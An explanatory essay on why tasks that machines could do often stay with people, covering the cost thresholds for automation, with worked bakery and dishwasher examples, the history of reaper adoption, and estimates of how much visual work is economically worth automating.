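# When Automation Does Not Pay: Niche Jobs, Handmade Goods and the Limits of Job Loss

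## Why a task a machine can do may stay with a person

Automation has changed farming, weaving and bookkeeping, and with generative AI (programs that produce text, images or code on request) it now reaches much of office work. Yet people still do many tasks that a machine could do. The cook in a small café washes the few pans by hand, and a couple hires a pianist for their wedding, though a recording would cost almost nothing. The café is saving money, while the couple is paying extra to have a person do the work. Anyone estimating how many jobs will survive automation has to consider these motives separately.

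### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a recognizable result, such as checking an invoice or icing a cake. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of jobs and their tasks. That is about 18 tasks per occupation, so a machine that takes over one of them leaves most of a typical job to the person.

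The effect on the rest of the job is harder to predict. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the tasks a machine can do. He gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents. The lawyer may use the free hours for strategy, and a better and cheaper service may bring in more clients. Or the clients may have no more legal work than before, in which case the firm needs fewer lawyers.

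The bundle of tasks in a job also affects whether a firm automates any of them. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it saves the firm the whole wage if no other task in the job needs a person, but the firm must keep paying the worker if 19 others do. So firms have more reason to automate narrow jobs, and Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. One reader of the essay inferred that a job with many linked tasks can look safe for years and then disappear abruptly once only one task remains to automate.

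### Exposure and adoption

Exposure is the share of work that a technology could technically do, whatever the cost. Adoption is a firm's decision to pay for the technology and use it. People often read exposure as a forecast of adoption, or even of layoffs. Imas notes that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 percent of it vanishing. The best-known exposure figures come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who found that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent. They counted a task as directly exposed if access to such a model would at least halve the time a person needs for it, so their definition still has a person doing the work.

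Researchers define "exposed" in different ways. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can handle a good part of it at sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost", so the measure includes some of the firm's decision about whether to automate. A definition that ignores cost is more useful here because it separates what a machine can do from what anyone will pay for.

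AI adoption is much lower than the exposure figures might suggest. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, 18 percent of US firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Two thirds of the firms using AI relied on it only to assist workers, and 2 percent of firms made AI-related cuts in employment. About one in ten AI-using firms had given AI a task that an employee used to do, according to data from the same federal survey in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. These figures are almost a year old, and firms expected to use more AI.

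Exposure scores help predict where people use AI, but some do so much better than others. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of US workers which of their tasks they used generative AI for. Existing scores accounted for between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations, and clerical workers used AI less than their scores implied. At most 70 percent of the workers doing any given task used AI for it.

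Cost and pay seem to partly explain why people still do tasks that machines can do. *Beyond Exposure* reports that, in German survey data, exposure alone accounts for 14 percent of the differences between occupations in AI use. A model that also includes the cost of using AI and each worker's productivity relative to pay accounts for 60 percent. Some of that improvement comes from the method, since the researchers inferred the cost of using AI from who had adopted it. Still, the direction is what one would expect if employers and workers compare the machine with the person already doing the work.

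### Build cost and running cost

Automating a task involves two kinds of cost. Build cost is the one-time cost of developing, adapting and installing a system, and it stays the same however much work the system does. Running cost grows with the amount of work and includes energy, computing, maintenance, and the labor of checking and correcting the result.

The US Department of Energy (2024) put the average cost of a basic standard-size household dishwasher at $470 installed, with $45 in operating costs in the first year, in 2022 dollars. It assumed 184 loads a year and a life of about 15 years, or roughly 2,800 loads. The $470 comes to 17 cents a load over that life, and running the machine adds about 24 cents, for a total of 41 cents.

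If the household runs only one load a month, the running cost per load hardly changes, but the $470 is spread over about 180 loads instead of 2,800, so the total cost rises to about $2.80 a load.

Whether the machine is worth that price depends on how much labor it saves. Someone still has to load and empty it, so this is partial automation, in which a machine does part of a task and a person does the rest. If the machine saves ten minutes a load and the person's time is worth $15 an hour, each load saves $2.50 of labor. The machine is a bargain at 184 loads a year. At one load a month it can do the job equally well, but it costs more than it saves, so washing by hand is the sensible choice. With these assumed figures, and ignoring interest, the two methods cost the same at about 14 loads a year.

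A machine can also cost more to run per item when there is little work for it. Natural Resources Canada's *Commercial dishwashers* advises restaurants to wash full racks, because the machines use the same amount of water and energy however full they are. Washing a half-empty rack therefore doubles the water and energy cost per plate.

With software, the build cost is less visible and often far larger. Someone has to collect examples of the firm's own work, adapt a general model to them, and connect the result to the systems the firm already uses. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system to do this would save some $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. An industrial bakery with 500 bakers on the same pay would save $1.4 million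 by automating the same task. Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the researchers behind the example, told Beth Stackpole in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?* that too few workers usually do any one task to justify building a system for it. By the team's estimate, only 23 percent of the pay for visual work went to tasks worth automating.

The bakery has almost no build cost if its bakers do this task. They can already see, smell and handle flour, and they understand an instruction the first time. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* says that "a worker has a bundle of skills", and the employer can use those skills on a new task without having anything built. Hiring and training cost money, but the bakery spreads that over everything a baker does in a day. A three-minute task that comes up twice a year costs six minutes of wages a year.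 A machine that needs $50,000 of setup can't match that, however little it costs to run afterward.

### Cost and preference

Some tasks stay with a person because there is too little of the work to cover the cost of a machine. A wedding pianist keeps the job because the couple values having a person play, which a machine producing the same notes would not give them. Imas calls the part of the economy that sells such things the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing and hospitality in it as well as handmade goods.

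Falling machine prices affect the two reasons differently. If the price of the dishwasher fell from $470 to $100, the household in the example would need only about three loads a year to justify buying one, instead of 14. Every fall in the build cost makes more small jobs worth automating. A shared service, meaning one system that a vendor sells to many firms, has the same effect because each bakery pays only part of the build cost. The process can be slow. Brookings estimates that costs have to fall exponentially to steadily increase the share of visual work worth automating, and that some tasks would not repay even a $1,000 system.

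A couple who hire a pianist have already turned down recorded music, which costs almost nothing, so cheaper machines don't change their reason for hiring one. The pianist's income still isn't safe, because buyers also consider the difference in price. Someone willing to pay $10 extra for a hand-thrown bowl will buy it at $30 when a factory bowl costs $20. If the factory bowl falls to $5, the hand-thrown one costs $25 extra, and the same person may well not buy it, even though they like handmade things as much as before.

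Preference is also harder to observe than cost. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and the return of comfortable seats. Only the notes require a person. Customers might like the ceramic cups and seats just as much with a machine behind the counter, so the reversal is consistent with Imas's account but does not prove it.

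### When the machine does the work badly

A third possibility is that Starbucks's automated stores gave worse service. Many tasks stay with people because machines still do them badly, which is easy to mistake for a matter of cost or preference.

A manager who says that a machine "isn't good enough" for a task may mean that making it good enough would cost more than the firm would pay. Developers can usually make an AI system more accurate with more data, more computing and a larger model, but each further gain costs more than the last. Li and colleagues base their account of automation on this pattern. Getting a system to a good standard may be fairly cheap, but going from there to the near-perfect accuracy that full automation often needs can cost many times more. Firms therefore often automate part of a task and leave the difficult remainder to a person.

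It matters for jobs whether a task stays with a person because of cost or quality, or because customers prefer a person. A caller who demands a human agent because the automated one keeps misunderstanding the question has no attachment to human agents, and the demand goes away once the software is fixed. A useful test is to imagine a machine that costs nothing and does the task exactly as well as the person. If the firm would switch to that machine, cost or quality was keeping the task with a person, but if customers would still pay for the person, the reason is preference. The test doesn't cover law and liability, which can also keep people in place, particularly in care and safety work.

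Surveys rarely separate the reasons a task stays with a person. Among North Carolina firms that did not plan to use AI, the NC Department of Commerce found that about 63 percent called it "not applicable" to their business, while about 7 percent mentioned cost. Cost may still matter to firms in the larger group. Nobody sells ingredient-checking cameras to five-person bakeries, for example, so the owner of one has probably never received a quote and would reasonably tick "not applicable". So might a funeral director whose clients want a person, or a roofer who knows of no machine that can do the work.

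A manufacturers' association, citing a federal survey, told the Department of Energy that 14 percent of households have a dishwasher but do not use it. These households already own the machine, so its price cannot be what stops them. They may have too few dishes to fill it, think they do a better job by hand, or like washing dishes.

### Delay or prevention

Each reason needs evidence of whether it delays job loss or prevents it. Cost seems only to delay it, since machines get cheaper. But a long delay can matter a great deal to workers. Brookings expects an early wave of disruption from automated visual work, followed by a period in which AI removes jobs more slowly than the economy ordinarily loses them. At that pace, many workers would retire or move on before a machine replaced them. And if some small tasks never become cheap enough to automate, people would keep doing them indefinitely.

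A preference for human work seems able to prevent automation even if the machine is free, but it is unclear how much work it can support. The economist Philip Trammell, replying to Imas, pointed out that people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend close to none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them other things to buy.

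## When replacing a worker pays

A firm that automates a task pays for the system at the start and collects the savings over several years. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the firm could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If the firm can earn 5 percent a year, $105 received a year from now has a present value of $100. Automation pays when the present value of the compensation saved exceeds the cost of building the system plus the present value of upkeep and running costs.

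### The threshold formula

Svanberg, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond AI Exposure*, apply this rule to computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They assume a system that does the task exactly as well as the worker, which leaves cost as the only difference between the two. Slightly simplified, their comparison needs these quantities:

- *n*, the number of workers at the firm who do the task
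- *w*, a worker's yearly wage
- *r*, total compensation divided by wages, since employers also pay for benefits
- *v*, the share of a worker's time that the task takes
- *B*, the build cost
- *U*, the yearly upkeep
- *c*, the yearly running cost of doing one worker's share of the task
- *L*, the number of years the system lasts
- *d*, the discount rate, which is the yearly return the firm could earn elsewhere

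Upkeep has its own symbol because it does not grow with the amount of work. A vision system loses accuracy as the things in front of the camera change, so engineers have to maintain it whether it inspects ten sacks of flour a day or ten thousand.

A firm that saves one dollar at the start of every year for *L* years has savings with a present value of *A* dollars, where

*A* = 1 + 1/(1 + *d*) + 1/(1 + *d*)² + … + 1/(1 + *d*)ᴸ⁻¹

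The firm should automate when

*A* × *w* × *r* × *v* × *n* > *B* + *A* × *U* + *A* × *c* × *n*

The left side is the present value of the compensation saved, and the right side is the full cost of the system. The cost threshold is the point where the two are equal. To find the number of workers at that point, move the running cost to the left and divide both sides by *A*. Calling that number *N* gives

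*N* = (*B*/*A* + *U*) / (*w* × *r* × *v* − *c*)

The numerator is what the firm pays each year just to have the system, with the build cost spread over the system's life. The denominator is what the firm saves per worker each year, after running cost. *N* is the minimum viable scale, in workers.

If running cost is at least as high as the compensation saved, the bottom of the fraction is zero or less, and no firm is large enough to gain from automating. This can happen when people have to check everything the system does. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) also adds a charge for the risk of unreliable output, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation. Because of that charge, a system that is otherwise cheaper than a worker can still be the wrong choice.

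### The bakery, step by step

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, where checking ingredients takes up about $14,000 of wages a year. That is $2,880 per baker, or 6 percent of a $48,000 salary. But US employers pay about $1.45 in total compensation for every dollar of wages, so the task costs the bakery closer to $4,174 per baker, or $20,900 a year.

The cheapest system in the paper costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. The researchers assume that data and computing are free (*c* = 0), so these amounts pay only for a small engineering team. The system lasts five years, and the discount rate is 5 percent.

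1. *A* is 1 + 0.952 + 0.907 + 0.864 + 0.823, or 4.546.
2. The build cost per year is $165,000 / 4.546, or about $36,300.
3. Adding upkeep of $122,840 gives about $159,100 a year.
4. Dividing by the $4,174 saved per baker gives 38.1.

So the bakery needs 39 bakers before the system pays. With the paper's full engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year in upkeep, the same calculation gives a total cost of $631,100 a year and a break-even point of 151.2 bakers.

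The cheapest system costs less per hour of checking in a larger bakery. Five bakers who each work 2,000 hours a year spend a total of 600 hours on checking. The system would do that work for $265 an hour, while a baker costs about $35. With 39 bakers, the system's cost falls to $34 an hour, and in an industrial bakery with 500 it is under $3.

The result also depends on how long the system lasts. Svanberg and colleagues test lives of two and ten years as well as five. The whole number of bakers needed in each case is:

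| System | Build cost | Yearly upkeep | Lasts 2 years | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $165,000 | $122,840 | 50 | 39 | 35 |
| Full engineering costs | $1,765,000 | $242,840 | 275 | 152 | 111 |

A longer life helps the expensive system far more, because most of its cost comes at the start. For the cheapest system, most of the cost is upkeep. Free installation would remove less than a quarter of the total cost, and the bakery would still need 30 bakers to cover the upkeep of $122,840 a year.

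These thresholds are only as reliable as the cost estimates behind them. The full engineering figures come from a single six-month project, described in 2021, which predicted time series and did not involve images. They leave out data and training, which cost more when the system has to be more accurate. The researchers also estimate that computing costs about 40 cents an hour, which comes to a negligible $48 a year for each baker's share of the checking.

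Other kinds of automation cost far less. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How to Automate Operations Without Breaking the Bank* (2025) describes tools that keep sales and customer service staff up to date on orders and delays, often for under $300. If a tool that cheap had no upkeep and saved 6 percent of one baker's time, it would pay for itself within a month. The vision system would pay off for the five-baker bakery only if its build cost and upkeep both fell by about 87 percent. That is a large drop, but Svanberg and colleagues use an estimate that computing alone gets about 22 percent cheaper every year.

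The formula can overstate the machine's savings because it credits the firm with 6 percent of each baker's compensation, even when the time saved is too little to cut a job. In a five-baker shop, that time adds up to less than a third of a job, and it is worth something only if the bakers use it to bake more or go home earlier on less pay. Health insurance costs the same either way. The time saved adds up to one full job only at about 17 bakers. At the 39-baker threshold it comes to 2.3 jobs, so a manager who wants the whole saving has to let two people go and find a useful way to spend the remaining time.

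### The reaper and the 46-acre farm

Economic historians long argued about the same formula, applied to wheat. Until the 1850s, most American farmers cut grain with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a light frame that lays the stalks in a row. Obed Hussey patented a horse-drawn reaping machine in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834. Yet farmers bought few reapers until the mid-1850s, as Karl Rhodes (2016) recounts in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*. The usual explanation for the timing was that the Crimean War had cut off Russian grain and pushed up the price of wheat.

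In 1966 the Stanford economist Paul David offered another, which was that most farms had been too small. A farmer who owns a reaper bears much the same yearly cost whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, while the wages it saves grow with every acre. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, writes out David's rule, which in words is:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labor saved per acre × daily wage)

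David took the yearly cost to be the purchase price multiplied by the sum of the depreciation rate and half the interest rate. He halved the interest rate because, over the life of the machine, the farmer has on average about half the price tied up in it. This is the bakery formula with acres in place of bakers. It has no term for upkeep, and Pomfret notes that leaving out repairs makes the threshold look lower than it was.

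*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* reports David's estimate that a farmer in the years 1849 to 1853 needed about 46 acres of grain to make a reaper pay. The average farm had about 25. Over the next four years, the shortfall shrank from 21 acres to 5. Farms had grown, but David gave more weight to the fall in the threshold. It fell because railroad building had made farm labor in the Midwest scarcer and more expensive relative to reapers.

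This explanation assumes that every farm had to own a whole reaper, but some farmers bought one together. In *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (1975), the economist Alan Olmstead drew a random sample from McCormick's sales ledgers. Two or more buyers had jointly bought 24 percent of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23 percent of those sold in 1859, not counting cases where the second name was only a backer for the loan. Some sales agents in Wisconsin, Illinois and Iowa recorded joint purchases at rates close to 40 percent.

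Farmers also hired reapers, or paid an owner to cut their grain. The going rate in the Midwest in the early 1850s was 50 to 75 cents an acre. At that price, a farmer with 25 acres could have the crop cut for $12.50 to $18.75 instead of buying a reaper for $120 or more. Hiring replaces the build cost with a running cost, so the farmer doesn't need enough acres to justify buying a reaper.

It is harder to say how common hiring was. Some of the evidence is advertising, such as McCormick's 1849 claim that many buyers had earned back the price in one season by harvesting for neighbors. Farmers' diaries, which Olmstead also cites, are better evidence because their writers weren't trying to sell reapers. Most reapers were sold to individual buyers, which would support David if those buyers had cut only their own grain.

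Olmstead also disputed David's numbers. David's threshold rises with the interest rate and falls with the life of the machine, and there was reason to doubt both. An Illinois farm committee in the 1850s assumed that a reaper lasted five years. In 1860 the manufacturer Manny offered one for $135 in cash or $145 in three payments over six months, which works out to 29 percent interest a year. A reaper that lasts ten years, bought at 6 percent interest, costs 13 percent of its price each year. If it lasts five years and the rate is 10 percent, it costs 25 percent a year, and the threshold nearly doubles.

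Lewis Jones (1977), in a *Comment* on Olmstead's article, pointed out that the corrected inputs raised the threshold by about 93 percent, although Olmstead had written that they more than doubled it. Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, accepted the correction but kept the conclusion, which was reasonable because a 93 percent increase is close to doubling. That increase raises David's threshold from 46 acres to about 89.

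Jones made the better point that some farms could be above the threshold even if the average farm was below it, and used the spread of farm sizes in Illinois in 1849 and 1859 to show where the larger ones stood. Pomfret had already applied the same idea to Ontario, counting the farms above the threshold instead of comparing it with the average farm size. The estimates followed the actual spread of reapers there between 1850 and 1870. Pomfret also found no record of a rental market in Ontario and argued that the layout of farms made it hard to move a reaper between them, though the thesis describes the case against cooperation as "far from proven".

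Later evidence favored Olmstead. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) assembled extensive new data on buyers of early reapers and found a surprising number of small farmers among them. Local markets for reaping and cooperative arrangements between neighbors had let the machine spread quickly. Olmstead and Rhode concluded that a threshold for each separate farm was not a useful model.

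David was right that an expensive machine needs a minimum amount of work to pay for itself, and that higher wages lower this minimum. But he measured the work farm by farm, when he should have counted all the acres one reaper cuts in a season. Two average farms with 25 acres each would together have passed his 46-acre threshold. Even if the threshold was 89 acres, four such farms would have been enough, and Pomfret estimates that a reaper could cut around 110 acres a season. In Ontario, farmers may seldom have shared reapers, so the individual farm may have been the right unit there.

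David also assumed that the reaper barely changed between the 1830s and the 1870s, but Olmstead showed that it had changed a great deal. The early machines were heavy and unreliable, and McCormick later admitted that the two he sold in 1840 were not very useful. Poor quality therefore explains some of the twenty-year delay, and a farmer with 200 acres might have been wise not to buy the first models. Pomfret, too, found that design improvements explained more of the reaper's spread in Ontario than changes in farm size or in wages and machine prices.

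A business may also reach the threshold after buying a machine, because the machine helps it grow. A farmer with a reaper can plant more wheat because the harvest will not depend on finding extra workers. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, found that between 1910 and 1960 larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors, and that adoption in turn made farms larger. A bakery with 30 bakers might likewise buy the system and then expand enough to use its full capacity, although it would need the customers.

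### Sharing a system between bakeries

The five-baker shop looks less safe from automation if several shops can share a system. Eight such shops together have 40 bakers, enough to justify the cheapest system, and 31 shops could cover the full engineering costs. A shared service could charge each shop a fee, as the owner of a reaper charged farmers by the acre.

Software should be easier to share than a reaper, because one vision system can serve every bakery in the country on the same morning. Wheat in one district ripens at about the same time, so neighbors all want a reaper in the same few weeks. Threshing, the job of beating the grain out of the cut stalks, could wait until after the harvest, so traveling crews could do it for many farms. A threshing machine cost $500 to $1,000 and needed nine men and ten horses to run, so few Midwestern farmers owned one, and the crews charged about five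 cents a bushel.

Unlike a reaper, which can cut any farmer's wheat, a system trained in one firm may be useless in another. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No outside vendor would have the pictures needed to train such a system, and the firm might not want to share them. A vendor selling a shared service also has to pay for some additional development for each new customer, and for persuading that customer to sign. The checking that a five-baker shop pays for over five years has a present value of about $95,000. If connecting the shop cost more than that, the vendor could not make money on it, however many other shops had joined.

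### Why a firm may wait

David's rule assumes that farmers expect next year's prices to be the same as this year's, which Pomfret calls static expectations. Around the Shenandoah Valley, the price of a McCormick reaper fell from about $155 in the early 1850s to about $120 by 1855, so a farmer just above the threshold in 1852 might have done better to keep the cradle for a few more harvests.

The same calculation works for a bakery with 40 bakers, one more than the minimum for the cheapest system. The system would save the bakery about $44,100 a year after upkeep and leave it about $35,600 better off in present value over five years. Suppose the build cost will fall by 30 percent next year, to $115,500, and the bakery plans to replace whatever system it has five years from now anyway. Waiting a year would lose it $44,100 in savings. But $115,500 paid next year is worth $110,000 today, so waiting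 would cut the build cost by $55,000 in present value. The bakery would gain about $10,900 by waiting, even though buying now would be profitable.

With *B′* as next year's build cost, the rule is to wait as long as one year's savings after upkeep and running cost are smaller than

*B* − *B′*/(1 + *d*)

A 20 percent fall in the build cost would save the 40-baker firm only $39,300, which is not enough to justify waiting. With a 30 percent fall, only firms with at least 43 bakers, up from 39, are better off buying the cheapest system at once. For the system with full engineering costs, the threshold rises from 152 to 200 because waiting saves much more on the build. Large firms still lose too much by waiting. A bakery with 500 bakers gives up over $1.8 million for each year it waits.

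Managers have to guess how fast the cost of automation will fall, and the price of computing is a poor guide. Svanberg and colleagues expect data and engineering costs to fall too, but less predictably, and the cost that falls most slowly ends up as most of the total.

A firm may also wait because it cannot get its money back. Suppose build costs are steady, but the 40-baker firm is about to learn whether a supermarket will renew its contract. Next year it will have either 60 bakers or 20, with equal odds. The average is still 40, which is above the threshold. But with 20 bakers the savings would not cover the upkeep, so the firm would switch the system off and lose the $165,000 build cost. If it waits for the supermarket's answer, it would build only if the contract is renewed, and the expected present value of the build cost falls to $78,600. The firm should wait, because it gives up $44,100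 of savings but avoids $86,400 of expected cost.

The reasoning depends on the build cost being unrecoverable. A reaper had some resale value. Between 1860 and 1880, one newspaper in the region, the *Hagerstown Herald and Torch Light*, carried 86 notices of farm sales that included a reaper. A used system trained on one bakery's flour would probably be hard to sell. Bakers are also easier to redeploy, since they can do other work in a slow month.

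Models that leave out switching costs can mislead about timing. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if AI keeps getting cheaper while human labor does not, a firm that is right to hand a task over completely to AI will never have reason to take it back. They assume that switching costs almost nothing. When switching costs $165,000, the machine can become cheaper than the worker well before a sensible firm would buy it.

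Some firms put off buying machines because they lack cash. Farmers have typically bought machines in good years and delayed in bad ones, whatever the relative cost of labor, according to Olmstead's *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*. Olmstead suspects that the war made some farmers even more cautious, because young men who might be called up had good reason to avoid debt. The reaper also needed horses, which the armies were using up in enormous numbers, so its full cost rose even where its price did not.

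A firm may also wait because of what it already has. A farmer with healthy horses has already paid for them, so he weighs the full price of a tractor against little more than the cost of feeding and looking after them. The comparison changes when the horses grow old. Olmstead and Rhode found that many farms kept both horses and tractors for years, though they attributed this mostly to the limits of early tractors. An employer can similarly wait for a baker to retire before automating, which avoids severance pay and the bad feeling dismissals cause. The job then disappears without a recorded layoff.

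## Two estimates of how much visual work is worth automating

The threshold formula shows whether one task is worth automating at one firm. Estimating how much work would stay with people across the economy requires applying it to many tasks at firms of every size. Researchers have done this twice for visual work, meaning tasks in which a person looks at something and makes a judgment about it. Svanberg and colleagues published the first estimate in 2024 and assumed that a firm automates either all of a task or none of it. In March 2026, Li and colleagues let each firm choose how much of a task to automate.

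### How the 2024 estimate works

Svanberg and colleagues went through nearly 20,000 O\*NET tasks and kept 420 in which software could do the visual part, such as examining X-ray images of airport bags. They excluded driving because it needs far more than a camera. They also excluded a costume attendant's check of how costumes look under stage lights, because it happens once per production and the standard is new each time.

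To estimate how accurate a system would have to be, the researchers asked people who knew each job how often a worker could be wrong and still count as qualified. They collected about nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the average for the other tasks, 92 percent accuracy.

The more accurate a system has to be, the more labeled images the firm has to collect. In the researchers' formula, the error rate is proportional to the number of images raised to the power −0.12, so halving the errors takes about 320 times as many images. If 1,000 images get a system to 92 percent accuracy, reaching 96 percent takes about 320,000. At a dollar an image, the cost rises from $1,000 to $320,000. About 40 percent of the tasks need more than 95 percent accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the formula.

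The other side of the comparison is the pay that each firm spends on the task. No survey records this, so the researchers divided each worker's pay among tasks according to O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is. The baker's 6 percent for checking ingredients was estimated this way rather than timed. They also assumed that a typical workplace employs equal numbers of people in ten occupations.

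### What it found

Visual tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming. Firms would save money by automating tasks that make up 23 percent of that pay, or about 0.4 percent of all pay. About 36 percent of jobs include at least one visual task, but only 8 percent include one worth automating.

The median employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost no visual work is worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees would automate less than a tenth of its visual work, and one the size of Walmart would still leave about 15 percent to people.

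When the researchers varied their cost assumptions one at a time, the share never rose above 33 percent. Assuming that the machine's work is worth twice as much as the worker's raised it to 30 percent. The share reaches 49 percent in the most generous case, where a firm gets its data and computing free and pays only for the small engineering team in the bakery example. Over five years that team costs about a quarter as much as the full engineering project, so cutting the engineering cost by three quarters and eliminating the data cost only about doubled the share.

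The cost of a system has to fall exponentially for the automated share of visual work to rise in a straight line, because firms spend very different amounts on the same kind of work. Some would save enough on a single visual task to justify a system costing over $100 million, while others would not save enough to cover one costing $1,000. When the price of a system falls from $10 million to $1 million, automation becomes worthwhile for tasks that would save between those amounts. Reaching the next group, which would save between $100,000 and $1 million, takes another tenfold cut.

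Svanberg and colleagues simulated how the share of visual work worth automating would change from 2022 as systems became cheaper. If the cost of a system halved every year, it would fall to a sixteenth of its starting level by 2026, and half of visual work would then be worth automating. People would still do some tasks in 2042. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Costs would take about 12 years to fall to a sixteenth at 20 percent a year, and about 26 years at 10 percent.

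In the halving scenario, people would lose 6 to 8 percent of visual work a year at the peak. For comparison, private employers eliminated about 11 percent of their jobs each year between 2017 and 2019 and created slightly more new ones.

### Automating part of a task

A system too inaccurate to replace a worker may still save the worker time. Li and colleagues estimate this saving by treating a visual task as a process of ruling out possibilities.

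Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally common types. Identifying one part takes three yes-or-no questions, because each question halves the possibilities. If software narrows the choice to two types, the worker has one question left, and the software has done two thirds of the work. Real jobs tolerate some mistakes. If the accepted error rate is equivalent to leaving half a question unanswered, the whole job is only two and a half questions. The software answers two of them, or 80 percent. In general,

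share of labor saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the software leaves) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job tolerates)

When the software leaves no more uncertainty than the job tolerates, the share is 1 and the firm can fully automate the visual part of the task. Li and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory that works like the count of questions.

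The formula assumes that a worker's time shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. The evidence for this starts with experiments from the early 1950s, in which people took longer to react when they had more options. An airport screener's work differs from those experiments, because someone given a shortlist of two still has to look at the picture, and looking may take most of the time. Li and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which showing AI predictions to radiologists did not always make their diagnoses more accurate.

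To find out what accuracy costs, they trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, number of images and model size. They fitted the results with a formula that is, in simplified form,

remaining uncertainty = *K* × (*α*/*D*ᵃ + *β*/*T*ᵇ + *σ*/*M*ᶜ + *G*)

Here *D* is the number of training images, *T* the number of training steps and *M* the size of the model. The other letters are constants that depend on how many categories the system has to tell apart. Adding images shrinks the first term, though by less with each additional batch, and does not affect the other two. Past a certain point, a firm has to increase all three inputs to make much progress.

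Li and colleagues compare a small and a medium-sized system. Combining their figures with the prices they list gives a rough five-year cost for each:

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model size (adjustable values) | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Labor saved, 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Labor saved, 500 categories | 35% | 75% |
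| Cost over five years | $3.8 million | $23.3 million |

For a task with two categories, such as telling good flour from bad, the larger system costs $19.4 million more and saves another 11 percent of the labor. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, a firm that spends less than about $1 million a year on the task should keep its workers. Between $1 million and $40 million, it should buy the smaller system and have people finish the work. The larger system is worth its price only above $40 million. A firm that chose its mix of inputs more carefully could reach 91 percent for less, so the upper threshold is probably too high. The pattern would still hold, because each step toward full automation costs more than the last without saving more labor.

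### What the 2026 estimate found

When applied to US firms one at a time, this model estimates that 10.8 percent of the pay for visual work is worth automating, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing.

Both estimates rise sharply when firms share a system. Li and colleagues calculate that 96.7 percent of visual work would be worth automating if one system served each industry group, a category about as broad as bakeries and tortilla makers. If one system served the whole economy, the share would reach 99.6 percent. Svanberg and colleagues had found a similar jump, from 23 to 88 percent, mostly from sharing within industry groups.

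| Share of visual pay worth automating | One system per firm | One system for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate, full automation only | 23% | 88% |
| 2026 estimate, full automation | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| 2026 estimate, partial automation | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026 estimate, total | 10.8% | 99.6% |

The swing is so large because very little of a vision system's cost depends on how much work it does. In the 2026 model, the engineering to build and maintain a system costs about $767,000 a year when spread over five years, no matter how much checking the system does. Few firms pay workers that much for one visual task. But an industry with 50,000 bakers would pay them about $209 million a year to check ingredients, and the engineering would cost less than 0.4 percent of that.

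The extra images and training needed for high accuracy do not grow with the amount of work either, so sharing spreads their cost too. That is why partial automation, which makes up most of the total at firm level, shrinks to 3.8 points when everyone shares. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this only if firms mostly build their own systems. Partial automation can also cover nearly all the visual work in a task, averaging 93 percent where one system serves an industry group.

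Some occupations would keep more of their visual work than others. Airport security screeners spend about 24 percent of their time on visual tasks, and at industry-group scale software would take over almost all of that, because most of the tasks involve fewer than ten categories. Zoologists and wildlife biologists spend about 13 percent of their time on two visual tasks, each with more than 250 categories. Software would do about 6 of those 13 percentage points, always with a person involved. It would do about 70 percent of the work of identifying animals but only about an eighth of the work of estimating plant and wildlife populations, which Li and colleagues split into ten separate judgments.

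### What stands in the way of sharing

Li and colleagues describe sharing within an industry as realistic in the near term, though they note that such services are generally not yet available. Svanberg and colleagues are more doubtful and expect most automation to come from cheaper systems instead.

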